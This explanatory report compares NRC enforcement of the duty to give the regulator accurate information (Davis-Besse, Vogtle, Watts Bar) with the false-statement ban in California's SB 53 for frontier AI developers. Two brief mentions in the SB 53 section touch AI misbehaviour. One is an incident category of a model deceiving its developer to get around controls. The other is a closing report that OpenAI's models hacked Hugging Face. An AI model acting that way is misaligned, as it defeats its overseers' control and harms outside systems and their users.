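FENOC changed its position within months, entering a deferred prosecution agreement in January 2006. Under such an agreement, prosecutors hold off on criminal charges while a company keeps to agreed terms. FENOC admitted the government could prove that its employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC. It agreed to pay $28 million, more than 100 times the fines for the two accuracy breaches. Over $23 million of this was fines, and $4.3 million went to community projects such as restoring wetlands and building energy-efficient homes. The Department of Justice said the financial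 penalty reflected the revenue FENOC had gained by misleading the NRC and delaying the inspection. The NRC's fines for inaccurate information did not depend on that revenue.

### The cases against individuals

Section 50.9 applied to FENOC, but not to the engineers and managers who prepared its letters. The government used two other laws against them.

The deliberate misconduct rule, 10 CFR 50.5, lets the NRC act against a person who deliberately causes a company to break the agency's requirements. The NRC (2005) used the rule to bar Siemaszko from NRC-licensed work. It found that he had deliberately given incomplete and inaccurate information about the removal of the boric acid, causing FENOC to violate section 50.9.

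The federal false-statements law, 18 U.S.C. 1001, makes it a crime to lie to any federal agency about a material fact or to conceal one from it. Prosecutors must prove that the person acted knowingly and wilfully, so unlike section 50.9, the law does not cover honest mistakes.

That difference shaped the trials. Geisen and Cook went on trial together in October 2007. Geisen admitted that the statements in his photograph captions were false, but testified that he had not known this at the time and had relied on colleagues with first-hand knowledge of the lid. As evidence that he had known, the prosecution pointed to Goyal's emails to him and the hold he had lifted in 2000. An investigator also testified that Geisen had admitted watching the inspection videos in August 2001, before FENOC sent its first letter.

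The judge told the jurors they could convict Geisen for deliberate ignorance if he had been aware of a high probability that the submissions were false. He said carelessness, negligence or foolishness was not enough. They acquitted Cook and convicted Geisen on three counts, in what the judge called a close case. Geisen received three years of probation, a $7,500 fine and 200 hours of community service, and could not work in the nuclear industry while on probation. His sentence also included four months of home confinement, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008).

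A second jury convicted Siemaszko in August 2008 on three of five counts, including concealing material information, and cleared him of two counts of making false statements, according to Claims Journal's *Jury* (2008). His part is hard to judge. He had tried to stop the restart in 2000 and later asked for larger openings in the structure above the lid, and EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* (2006) calls him the "whistleblower" in the case. But he had also supplied the inflated inspection figures. Goyal, who had objected to those figures but signed anyway, and three other employees avoided trial through deferred prosecution agreements.

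In July 2010, the Sixth Circuit upheld Geisen's conviction and, in *United States v. Siemaszko* (Gibbons, 2010), Siemaszko's conviction. One of the three judges would have given Geisen a new trial. The jury had heard that four prosecution witnesses had negotiated with the government to avoid charges, but not that Geisen had turned down a similar deal.

Geisen asked the Supreme Court to review the instruction on deliberate ignorance, which the Department of Justice defended in its *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2010). His lawyers' reply brief, which is on the website of NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, noted that thousands of mid-level managers deal with federal officials every day. The lawyers feared that a manager could become a criminal by preparing badly for a meeting. The trial judge's warning about carelessness was meant to prevent that, but jurors may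 find it hard to tell a manager who avoided the truth from one who didn't bother to check.

The NRC's case against Geisen ended differently from the criminal case. The agency had suspended him from nuclear work in January 2006 over misrepresentations that the NRC (2006) described as "almost identical" to those in the criminal case. In August 2009 a licensing board within the NRC set the order aside. The NRC's Commissioners upheld the board a year later, six weeks after the Sixth Circuit had upheld Geisen's conviction. The NRC's order therefore failed even though a criminal court, applying the strictest standard of proof in American law, had convicted him of misleading the agency. In September 2010 the Commission issued a Staff Requirements memorandum asking its lawyers and staff to review how NRC enforcement and criminal prosecutions affect each other.

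Nearly nine years had passed since the letters. The NRC could fine FENOC for inaccurate information without establishing what any one employee knew. Having to establish this made the cases against individuals slow and their results uneven.

### What the NRC could have checked

The accuracy duty gave the NRC grounds to charge FENOC, but the physical damage exposed the false statements. The plant's files already held evidence that the statements were false. Goyal's 1996 report recorded the limits of the inspection, and a 1998 report described an uneven layer of boric acid over most of the lid. The NRC had resident inspectors on site throughout.

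Hiser and his colleagues had questioned FENOC's claims for weeks, but on 8 November they watched only the video excerpts that Geisen chose. When Hiser reviewed the same tapes during the 2002 investigation, he saw "a lot more boron than we had expected". If they had watched the full tapes in 2001, they would probably have found evidence contradicting FENOC's letters before the NRC relied on them.

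There were also signs outside the reactor. Boric acid was clogging the air coolers in the containment building, and staff had to change the filters on a radiation monitor increasingly often because of boric acid and rust. Water leakage from unknown places was also increasing. According to Leidich, FENOC had told the NRC about its efforts to trace the cause, so the agency knew of at least some of these symptoms. The NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, examined the agency's oversight of the leakage and corrosion during the April 2000 shutdown in a 29-page inquiry dated October 2003.

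Later checks found problems in other letters. FENOC reviewed about a fifth of what Davis-Besse had sent the NRC between January 1996 and March 2002, then widened the sample because several of the first documents reviewed might also have been materially incomplete or inaccurate. The NRC separately cited a November 1998 letter that did not disclose problems with coatings and debris inside the containment building. After an accident, this material could have clogged a screen in the emergency cooling system.

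## Vogtle and Watts Bar: penalties where no accident followed, and how often the rule is used

The NRC penalises inaccurate information even when a plant suffers no damage, unlike at Davis-Besse, where the false answers were discovered because acid had nearly eaten through the reactor's lid. In 1994 it proposed a $200,000 fine because managers at the Vogtle plant in Georgia had overstated how reliably an emergency generator started, and had then given wrong explanations for the error. In 2020 it proposed fines of $903,471 over a reactor start-up at Watts Bar in Tennessee. About a third of that amount was for inaccurate information, the only part that remained after the NRC revised the case in 2021.

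### The diesel count at Vogtle

A reactor needs electricity to cool its fuel even when it is shut down. On 20 March 1990, Vogtle's Unit 1 was shut down for refuelling when it lost grid power. One of its two backup diesel generators, 1B, was out of service for maintenance, and the other, 1A, failed. Georgia Power, which ran the plant, declared an emergency. It later agreed not to restart the reactor until the head of the NRC's regional office was satisfied that restarting it was safe.

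The NRC asked Georgia Power to address the generators' reliability in its case for restarting the reactor. On 9 April the company told the agency, in a presentation and a letter, that generator 1A had started 18 times and 1B 19 times since 20 March, and that "no failures or problems have occurred during any of these starts." Three days later the NRC gave permission to restart.

The figure for 1B was wrong. The NRC found that three of the 19 starts had problems. The generator shut itself off on 22 March because its oil was too hot and on 23 March because its cooling water pressure was low, and on 24 March an alarm signalled that the cooling water was too hot. The other 16 starts were successful, but four of them came before the last fault, so only 12 were consecutive. The consecutive count is more useful because it shows how the generator performed after staff had dealt with its faults.

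The error began when Vogtle's general manager asked a superintendent to count the successful starts without telling him where the count should begin or what "successful" meant. The superintendent went through the control-room logs and reported the totals orally. The general manager knew that 1B had run into problems during its overhaul, but he did not check whether the count included them.

The NRC considered the error material because it had asked about the generators' reliability and had relied partly on the answer when it allowed the restart. It objected that senior managers had shown too little regard for accuracy on a subject they knew the agency cared about. It acknowledged that the violations mattered for reasons other than their effect on the plant's safety. It did not claim that 12 successful starts were too few, or that it would have kept the reactor shut if it had known about the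 error.

### Three attempts to put it right

On 19 April, Georgia Power repeated the claim in a revised form in a formal report on the emergency. The acting assistant general manager for plant support had by then pointed out that 1B had shut itself off after 20 March, so the company counted only starts made after a "comprehensive test program" and claimed at least 18 for each generator. But the managers had not settled when this programme ended, and they later admitted that they could not identify the first start in the count. The superintendent had also told two of them that he began counting on 20 March, before the programme could have finished. The NRC put the true figures at 10 for 1A and 12 for 1B.

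The manager who had raised the objection then listed 1B's starts and gave the list to the general manager on 30 April. By 2 May the company had confirmed that all its statements about the count were wrong. A senior vice president told the NRC that a correction would follow and asked the company's internal auditors to find the cause. The auditors checked the generator records, but their list of people contacted did not include the general manager or the superintendent.

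The correction letter, sent on 29 June, gave the right numbers for the April report but blamed the discrepancy partly on "diesel start record keeping practices". The manager in charge of the generator start logs knew this was wrong, because nobody had used his logs for the original count, but he voted to approve the letter. The employee who had drawn up the list told four colleagues that the real cause was human error and that the letter failed to clarify the 9 April figures, although this was one of its stated purposes. They did not resolve his objections before the letter went out.

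Allen Mosbaugh, a Vogtle employee, had recorded conversations about the count. In June 1990 the NRC's regional office received an allegation that senior officials had made false statements about the generators, and in August it sent a special inspection team. The team told Georgia Power that the company still had not explained the 9 April figures.

The company tried again in a letter of 30 August, which blamed confusion between a "successful start" and a "valid test", and a counting error by the superintendent. At a review meeting the day before, the general manager had admitted that the superintendent was not confused about those terms when he made the count, but defended the sentence because other people had been confused later. The letter also left out the general manager's own part in the mistake.

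The NRC treated the false explanations as separate violations. The explanations were material because they could have led the agency to believe Georgia Power had found the cause, or to stop asking questions too early. An operator therefore must be accurate about why it made a mistake as well as about the original facts.

### Carelessness or intent

NRC officials described the managers' state of mind in different ways. The agency's Office of Investigations concluded that the senior vice president had submitted a false statement in the June letter with "at a minimum, careless disregard". According to an excerpt from its findings, the office reached a similar conclusion about the August letter and the vice president responsible for Vogtle. The current Enforcement Policy treats careless disregard as wilful.

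The May 1994 notice used milder language. It called the managers' conduct "performance failures" and described the original count as informal and poorly defined. It said the evidence raised a question about whether the company had been trying to defend its April figures rather than check them, but did not resolve that question.

The NRC could do so because the accuracy duty applies whatever the speaker intended. It rated the violations together at severity level II for four reasons, none of which required proof that anyone had lied: the company knew the information was important, the errors kept recurring, senior managers were heavily involved, and the company seemed unable or unwilling to fix the problem despite its own staff's warnings.

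The base penalty for a level II problem was then $80,000. The NRC added 50 per cent because it had found most of the violations itself, and another 100 per cent because NRC staff and Georgia Power's staff had repeatedly warned the company about inaccuracies. This brought the total to $200,000.

### The charge that the NRC withdrew

One of the five original charges concerned moisture in the compressed air that starts the generators, which can be a problem. In its 9 April letter, Georgia Power attributed early reports of high moisture to a faulty instrument. The NRC charged that this was incomplete, because plant records showed that moisture had also risen when staff left the air dryers out of service or repressurised the system after maintenance.

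Georgia Power replied that its letter dealt only with readings taken after the March emergency, and that the older problems were irrelevant to them. The NRC agreed, and its *Modified Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1995) withdrew the charge because the agency had not needed the maintenance history to decide on the restart. "Complete" therefore meant containing what the NRC needed for the decision in front of it, rather than everything the company knew about the subject.

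The company admitted the other four violations, and the fine stayed at $200,000. The NRC accepted that poor record-keeping might have contributed to the trouble at the time, but still held that the June explanation was wrong.

The NRC took no formal action against the six employees it had asked the company to account for, beyond letters reaffirming its criticism of their work. George Bockhold, Vogtle's former general manager, acknowledged his role and agreed to undergo training and to stay out of line management at nuclear plants until he had finished it. At least four of the others denied the failures the NRC attributed to them. The agency thought the publicity and the effort of responding would probably prevent a repeat, and said it had no present concerns about anyone's integrity, provided that Bockhold and the company kept their commitments.

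The diesel reports also became an issue in a separate case before an NRC licensing board over the transfer of Vogtle's licence to another company, Southern Nuclear. Georgia Power (1995) was still filing arguments about the reports in November 1995, more than five years after the count.

### The start-up at Watts Bar

On 11 November 2015, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the US government, was restarting Unit 1 at Watts Bar after a maintenance shutdown. As a reactor heats up, its cooling water expands, and operators have to drain some to control the level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the pressure. Watts Bar had three drain lines. The normal one was closed for a valve repair. To continue heating the reactor, the operators had to close the second, which ran through the residual heat removal system, leaving only a backup line.

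The operators doubted that it would be enough. Staff in the Outage Control Center, which managed the schedule, urged them to carry on, and the shift manager told them to proceed. The water level in the pressurizer then rose uncontrollably, from about 45 per cent to 79 per cent in an hour and twenty minutes. Before the level set off the high-level alarm, the operators reopened the second line, using steps that were not in their procedures. The level returned to normal, and the operators continued the start-up later that day, once the valve repair was complete. According to the NRC's *Office of Investigations Report No. 2-2016-042 and Apparent Violations* (2020), the operators recorded neither the rise nor how they stopped it in the plant's logs.

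The NRC heard about the event later that month. On 18 December its investigators interviewed the shift manager. He told them that nobody had raised concerns about the start-up, that he had believed the backup line would work, and that nobody outside the control room had influenced his decision.

The NRC's *Evaluation of Violations After TVA Response* describes how his emails and later interviews with people outside the NRC contradicted this account. He had written that others talked him into going ahead, that senior management had really made the decision, and that he had not told the NRC so. He later admitted that he had no idea whether the backup line would work and suspected it would not. He had also known that the operators did not want to proceed.

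His false account was material because the NRC was inspecting the event when it interviewed him. This was enough even though the agency was not deciding whether to let the reactor run, which it had been doing at Vogtle. The operators had left the episode out of the logs, so the agency needed, more than usual, an honest account from the people who were there.

### Six accusations, one proved

After an investigation that ended in May 2019, the NRC listed 12 apparent violations. Six of them concerned inaccurate or incomplete information, and the agency eventually upheld only the one about the shift manager's interview. The NRC's *Summary of Resolution of Apparent Violations* describes the five it dropped:

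- a written answer to the NRC's resident inspector, which said that staff had opened the second drain line's valves to allow the repair, although the repair had started hours earlier and the operators had actually been trying to stop the water rising
- a slide about the start-up, shown to NRC staff in January 2016
- an internal report on the causes of the event. A draft had blamed both the control room and the Outage Control Center
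- a slide at a meeting in February 2016, which criticised the control-room crew for the decision and said the Outage Control Center had not recognised or challenged it
- talking points for two phone calls between TVA's nuclear chief and senior NRC managers in March 2016, and a report sent to the agency that month

TVA argued that its staff had been forthright and had relied on the best information they had. The NRC did not explain in detail why it dropped each accusation, writing only that the evidence, including what TVA had told it, did not show a violation. It also dropped part of the accusation about the December interviews because it found no violation in the operations superintendent's answers, although he too had denied that anyone raised concerns.

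In the covering letter to its *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2020), the NRC accused TVA's senior managers and staff of failing to communicate with "candor, clarity, and integrity" on several occasions, but the only violation of the accuracy rule that it cited was by a shift manager. One plausible reason is that the NRC could compare his answers with definite evidence in his emails, while a slide about the causes of an event is partly a matter of judgement. The result is still uncomfortable, because the shift manager whose statements led to the fine was also the person who said senior management had made the decision.

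### How $903,471 became $303,471

The NRC cited five violations in November 2020. Three concerned how staff had run the plant, one the missing log entries, and one the shift manager's account. TVA contested the penalties for all but the last, and the NRC revised its decision in July 2021:

| Violation | Penalty proposed in November 2020 | Outcome in July 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing the start-up despite doubts about whether it would work | None | Upheld, no penalty |
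| Reopening the second drain line without first starting its pump | $300,000, together with the missing log entries | Downgraded, no penalty |
| Leaving the episode out of the logs | Included in the $300,000 above | Upheld, no penalty |
| Changing the start-up procedure without the required review | $300,000 | Downgraded, no penalty |
| The shift manager's false account | $303,471 | Upheld, $303,471 |

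The procedure change shows how much these charges depended on intent. Two days before the start-up, a manager replaced an instruction to raise the cooling water to between 135 and 160°F with one to "initiate" heating to that range. Operators could then move on without waiting for the water to warm up. He put this through as a minor edit, which needed less review. The NRC first called this deliberate misconduct. TVA maintained that he thought he was following the rules, and the agency decided it lacked the evidence to prove otherwise. It reached the same conclusion about the drain line.

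Once the NRC stopped treating the two violations as wilful, it graded them by their safety significance, which was very low. The start-up had caused no actual harm, though the agency thought it could have been serious in other circumstances. Neither violation could then lead to a fine.

The missing log entries are harder to classify because the NRC cited them under a rule on quality records, not the accuracy rule, but graded them under the same part of its Enforcement Policy as the shift manager's account, according to its *Revised Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty*. The NRC kept the violation at severity level III because the missing entries had hindered its review. It imposed no fine because TVA had taken adequate steps to correct the problem.

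The NRC concluded that the shift manager, by contrast, had known his account was false. It rated the violation at level II, which carried a base penalty of $240,000. TVA had not identified the violation on its own, and the NRC judged that TVA had done too little about the wilful conduct, so it doubled the penalty to $480,000. It then reduced the penalty to $303,471, the legal maximum for one day. TVA did not dispute the violation, its severity or the amount, and the NRC gave it 30 days to pay.

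The NRC (2020) also issued violations to two managers and a plant operator in November 2020. The agency cited two licensed operators for non-wilful violations connected with the decision to continue the start-up, so at least some of the action against individuals did not depend on dishonesty.

### How often the NRC uses the rule

The NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees* lists the agency's more serious enforcement actions, with the severity level, any fine and a short description, but has no column for the rule a company broke. Anyone counting accuracy cases has to read the descriptions, and some combine several problems. A 1998 entry for the Vermont Yankee plant, for example, gives one $55,000 penalty for "design control, corrective actions, and reporting". Not every escalated action brings a fine. In 2000 the same plant received only a notice after a former manager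 deliberately broke a procedure.

The penalties below are not a complete list, and so they cannot show how many cases the NRC brings in a typical year. They do give an idea of the sums involved:

| Plant | When the misstatements occurred | Subject | Penalty proposed for inaccurate information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle | 1990 | Diesel generator starts | $200,000 in 1994 |
| Davis-Besse | 2000–2001 | Reactor-lid cleaning and inspections | $230,000 in 2005 |
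| Vogtle | 2016 | Records of equipment checks that staff had not completed | $145,000 in 2018 |
| Watts Bar | 2010–2015 | Adequacy of the external power supply | $145,000 in 2019 |
| Watts Bar | 2015 | Shift manager's account of the start-up | $303,471 in 2020 |

The NRC (2018) proposed the second Vogtle penalty for the missed checks as well as the false records. In the first Watts Bar case, the NRC found that TVA had submitted inaccurate information multiple times over four and a half years, while the NRC was licensing one reactor and amending the licence of another. The penalty was less than half of what TVA later faced for what one employee said in an interview. The later penalty was larger mainly because the NRC found that the employee had acted deliberately and gave TVA no credit for finding or correcting the violation.

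A year with many penalties may reflect what companies did much earlier, because the NRC proposed these penalties between about one and nine years after the first misstatement. A list of proposed fines can also overstate what companies finally owe. The NRC's *2020 Reactor Actions* records $903,471 for Watts Bar, but the agency later withdrew $600,000 of that. A count of penalties also leaves out the five accusations of inaccurate information that the NRC investigated at Watts Bar and dropped.

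Enforcement counts omit misstatements the NRC never finds. At Vogtle in 1990 the investigation followed an allegation, and at Watts Bar the shift manager left a trail of emails. A manager who told the same story but wrote nothing down would have been much harder to catch. Employees may also keep quiet. In March 2016 the NRC warned TVA that operators at Watts Bar feared retaliation if they raised safety concerns. If fewer people speak up, or the NRC inspects less often, cases could fall while misstatements rise.

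It is just as hard to tell whether the penalties deter anyone. Vogtle staff falsified records in 2016, two decades after the diesel case, but a different company ran the plant by then, and one repeat violation in that time is little evidence of how many others the first fine prevented. Watts Bar is no better as a test, because the NRC did not propose a penalty for TVA's inaccurate licensing information until 2019, four years after the shift manager's interview. There is also no obvious comparison group of American reactors, because the accuracy duty has covered all of their operators since 1987.

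## California's SB 53: the ban on materially false or misleading statements

The ban on false statements in California's SB 53 is three sentences long. Public.Law prints it as subdivision (e) of section 22757.12, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Paragraph (A) applies to every frontier developer. It prohibits any "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk that the company's own frontier models pose, or about how the company manages that risk. Paragraph (B) forbids large frontier developers from making such a statement about how they implement or comply with their frontier AI frameworks. There is an exception for statements that the developer made in good faith, if they were also "reasonable under the circumstances".

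### Who must not mislead, and about what

The ban applies to the developer, not to its managers, engineers or contractors. An employee's false remark can therefore violate the ban only if it counts as the company's own statement, and SB 53 has no rule for deciding when it does. A chief executive's speech about the company's safety tests would almost certainly count, but an engineer's post on a personal social media account is a harder case.

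The developer doesn't have to be Californian. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told legislators at a September 2025 hearing that it applies to companies doing business in the state (CalMatters, transcript of *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025).

Neither paragraph specifies an audience, so a developer can breach the ban by misleading a customer, a journalist or an investor, as well as a state official. The statement doesn't have to appear in a document that SB 53 requires, so the ban also covers interviews and blog posts.

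Paragraph (A) covers only statements about catastrophic risk from the developer's own frontier models, so a company that misdescribes a rival's model does not breach it.

Paragraph (B) will probably be easier to enforce, because it concerns what the company did. Suppose a large developer's framework promises that two outside firms will test each new model, and the developer announces that both have done so when only one has. The Attorney General could prove this false from contracts and test reports. Disproving "our model poses no catastrophic risk" would require showing that the model did pose such a risk, which may be impossible if no disaster has happened and experts disagree.

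### Half-truths, redactions and corrections

The word "misleading" covers some omissions. A developer might test ten times whether its model can help a novice make a dangerous virus, then publish only the nine reassuring results as if they were the full set. Every published number would be true, but readers would believe something false. The ban does not apply if the developer publishes nothing about the tests.

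The ban also does not require a developer to correct earlier statements, because the exception depends on whether a statement was reasonable when the developer made it. If a developer publishes a sound assessment in March and learns in April that its tests missed something, it does not breach the ban by failing to correct the March statement. Repeating it in May would be a new statement, and the developer could no longer claim good faith. It is less clear whether a company "makes" a statement by leaving it on a website after learning that it is wrong.

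When developers redact their published documents, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. Readers who know that something is missing are less likely to be misled. But the ban on false or misleading statements still applies to the remaining text. For example, a claim that every test succeeded is still false if the company has redacted the one that failed.

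Outsiders would struggle to discover this. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (September 2025). SB 53 only requires the developer to keep them. The state could presumably demand them in a lawsuit, but it would first need a reason to sue.

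### What "materially" leaves open

SB 53 does not define "materially" in the ban. A court could borrow the NRC's test, but it would have to decide whose judgement the error must be capable of influencing, since SB 53 covers statements to anyone.

Some cases would be easy to decide under any legal test. A developer that claims 40 outside experts tested its model when 38 did has probably not misled anyone about anything important. But a developer that claims the experts tested the model before release, when they tested it a month afterwards, has given readers a false reason to trust the decision to release it.

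The phrase "materially false or misleading" is also slightly ambiguous. "Materially" clearly applies to "false", but a lawyer could argue that it does not apply to "misleading", so that any misleading statement, however trivial, would be a breach. A court would probably reject this reading, because it would punish trivial misleading statements while allowing trivial false ones.

### Honest mistakes and careless ones

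The ban does not require the Attorney General to prove that anyone lied. To use the exception, a developer must have acted both in good faith and reasonably. A company might sincerely announce, after one afternoon of testing, that its model cannot help anyone build a weapon. Even if it acted in good faith, it could not use the exception, because it did not act reasonably. A company with thorough and reassuring test results could not use the exception for the same announcement if its leaders privately believed the tests were botched, because it would not have acted in good faith.

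This is harder to apply to large companies, because the person making a statement often doesn't know whether it is true. A chief executive may sincerely repeat a claim that an engineer at the company knows is false. David Geisen, a manager at Davis-Besse, similarly explained that he had relied on colleagues, and it took a criminal trial to resolve the matter. SB 53 has no rule about whose knowledge counts as the company's.

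SB 53 also does not specify who must prove good faith. Under the exception, the subdivision "does not apply" to certain statements, which looks like a defence for the company to prove. But the committee's September analysis describes the exception as limiting what counts as a false or misleading statement. On that reading, the Attorney General might have to disprove good faith. The burden of proof could decide a close case, since most of the evidence about what the company believed would be in its own emails and test records.

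### The penalty, and who escapes it

A large frontier developer that breaches the ban faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law). Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. For a company just over the $500 million annual revenue threshold for a large developer, the maximum per violation is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

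The total could be higher, because the section does not define what counts as one violation. If a company repeats one false claim in ten interviews, a court might count one violation or ten.

Paragraph (A) forbids smaller frontier developers to mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, but the penalties in section 22757.15 apply only to large developers. A well-funded start-up with few customers could therefore train a very powerful model and lie about its dangers without facing a penalty under SB 53. The state might be able to use another law against it, such as California's general statute on unfair business practices.

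Enforcement will also depend on staff. According to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), the state's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, estimated that it would need eight people and about $2 million a year. The department said it could not do the work without extra funding. The estimate appears to predate the final bill, because it includes the cost of setting up incident reporting, which the legislature later gave to the Office of Emergency Services. Even so, eight lawyers, analysts and support staff would have little time to check developers' claims unless someone tipped them off.

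Those tips may come from employees. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the law, including a false statement. But legislators removed contractors from these protections, so the law does not protect the outside specialists whom developers hire to test their models. These specialists may be the first to notice that a company has misreported their results.

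### How the ban works with the other duties

Section 22757.15 also penalises large developers that fail to publish a required document in proper form, report an incident or follow their own framework. The good-faith exception applies only to the ban on false or misleading statements, so a company that sincerely but wrongly believed it was following its framework can still owe a penalty.

To see how these duties overlap, suppose a large developer's framework promises that outside evaluators will test every new model for help with biological weapons before release. To meet a launch date, staff skip the test. The company has already broken its duty to follow the framework. What it writes in its transparency report determines whether it has broken anything else:

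| What the transparency report contains | Breach of the false-statement ban? | Breach of the duty to publish? |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that outside evaluators tested the model | Yes, unless the exception applies | Probably, since the report must give the true extent of their involvement |
| Nothing about outside evaluators | Only if the rest of the report implies that they tested it | Yes, since this is a required topic |
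| An admission that staff skipped the test | No | No |

The company could owe up to $3 million in the first case, if a court counts each breach separately, and up to $1 million in the last. SB 53 therefore gives the company a financial reason to admit the failure, though admitting it also gives the Attorney General evidence of the breach.

The company could avoid this by changing its framework before release. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, so for up to a month the public may be reading a framework that the company no longer follows. If the company claimed during that time to be following its published framework, it could breach the ban even if it met the deadline.

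The duty to report incidents fills fewer gaps than it seems to. Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the office must include the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

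Three of the four kinds of incident that companies must report require actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. A company can lawfully keep quiet about any other incident, but anything it does say about catastrophic risk must not be misleading.

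The ban applies to incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use. These documents are exempt from California's public records law, so only officials with access, not journalists or researchers, can compare them with the company's public statements.

### How the wording changed in 2025

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). An early version seems to have dealt with false statements only indirectly. The California Legislature's *SB 53* describes a rule that would have barred developers from punishing employees for reporting false or misleading statements about the management of "critical risk".

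The ban appeared in the bill's 8 July version. Wiener had turned the bill into a transparency bill that, unlike SB 1047, did not make developers liable for harm caused by their models. He summed up the change on social media as "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The July ban covered statements about catastrophic risk and its management, with no exception for honest mistakes. The bill left the penalties blank but provided for a higher one if a violation was wilful or reckless.

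Amendments agreed for a hearing on 16 July extended the ban to statements about following the company's own safety protocol, the document that later became the framework. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier *SB 53* (2025) sets out the new text, which also replaced the blanks with penalties that depended on whether the violation created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe and whether the company knew about it.

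By 5 September, legislators had divided the ban into paragraphs (A) and (B), added the exception and replaced the scale with a single maximum. The committee's September analysis presents these among several changes that narrowed the bill, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. That is true of the worst cases, but the new maximum is higher for several others:

| False statement by a large developer | Maximum penalty, July amendments | Maximum penalty, final law |
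|---|---|---|
| Honest and reasonable, creating no danger | $10,000 | None |
| Honest but unreasonable, creating no danger | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Knowingly false, creating no danger | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowingly false, creating danger | $1 million, then $10 million for repeat violations | $1 million |

A court must still consider severity, so a careless but harmless statement is unlikely to cost anything near $1 million. The July version was closer to the NRC's rule, in which intent mainly affects the punishment. In the final law, good faith can mean there is no breach.

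The July amendments would also have given companies 30 days to fix a first minor violation without a penalty. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wanted at least 60 days in the final law, and objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". They had a point about late or incomplete documents, which the good-faith exception does not cover. A grace period makes less sense for a false safety claim, since correcting the claim does not undo decisions people based on it.

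Two other changes weakened paragraph (B) without altering its wording. The July version required companies to describe their safety protocols "in specific detail", whereas the final law requires them to describe how they "approach" each topic. Legislators also dropped independent audits, which would have identified any part of a protocol too unclear to determine whether the company had followed it. If a company promises to consult outside experts "where appropriate", for example, it would be hard to prove that a claim of compliance is false.

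### Whether the ban rewards silence

The ban could discourage warnings as well as reassurances, because exaggerating a danger can also mislead people. If a company's researchers expected a disaster that most experts thought unlikely, its lawyers might worry that a court would find a public warning unreasonable.

SB 53's disclosure duties partly prevent this for large developers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported the bill partly because it feared that competition would otherwise give developers a reason to cut back their voluntary safety disclosures. If that is right, without SB 53 companies would have gradually published less, rather than discussing risk frankly.

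The reply is less convincing outside the required documents. SB 53 doesn't require a company to give interviews or let its researchers write about their fears. A smaller frontier developer can also avoid the subject in its transparency report, which doesn't have to include a risk assessment. But smaller developers have less to fear from the ban, since they face no penalty for violating it.

Large developers will probably make more formal disclosures and speak more guardedly. Officials may prefer this because they can compare one written risk summary with the next. The public could learn less about problems if it used to rely on candid remarks from staff.

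### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits a state's power to forbid or compel speech. SB 53 does both, so a company could challenge the ban and the duty to publish on different grounds.

States can punish fraud and misleading advertising, but a statement does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military honours. Paragraph (A) covers statements that resemble advertising, such as a system card that customers read before choosing a model. It also covers statements closer to political debate, such as a chief executive's essay on whether the company's next model could cause a catastrophe.

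California could answer that the ban applies only to material statements by companies about their own models and conduct, and that the exception protects reasonable opinions. This answer is strong for paragraph (B), because whether a company ran a promised test is a question of fact. It is weaker when a company sincerely holds an opinion about catastrophic risk that a court considers unreasonable. Experts disagree widely about these risks, and a judge would have to decide how far a company's opinion may differ from the mainstream before it becomes unlawful.

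Courts have begun to consider compelled disclosure in a case about another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The AI company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to speak and to reveal trade secrets (Sokhansanj, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, 2026). In March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal found that the law probably does not violate the First Amendment (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026).

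The state's win was only preliminary. Lawfare notes that Bernal saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, and that he examined the law more closely than courts have traditionally examined business disclosure rules. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California. In summer 2026, CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) said a ruling was expected later that year.

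LawAI, a legal research group, points out that SB 53's publication duties could face the same kind of challenge. They may be harder to defend in one respect, because assessing a catastrophic risk takes more judgement than listing datasets. But developers write their own frameworks, so California is not dictating their conclusions.

Even a final victory for xAI in the AB 2013 case would not directly affect subdivision (e), because that case does not concern a ban on false statements. But it could still change how the ban works in practice. If a court struck down the duty to publish risk assessments and left the ban in place, large developers could avoid most of their legal risk by saying nothing.

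### Proposals to change the law

In August 2026, a month after its models hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Politico reported that the incident had fallen outside the law's disclosure rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

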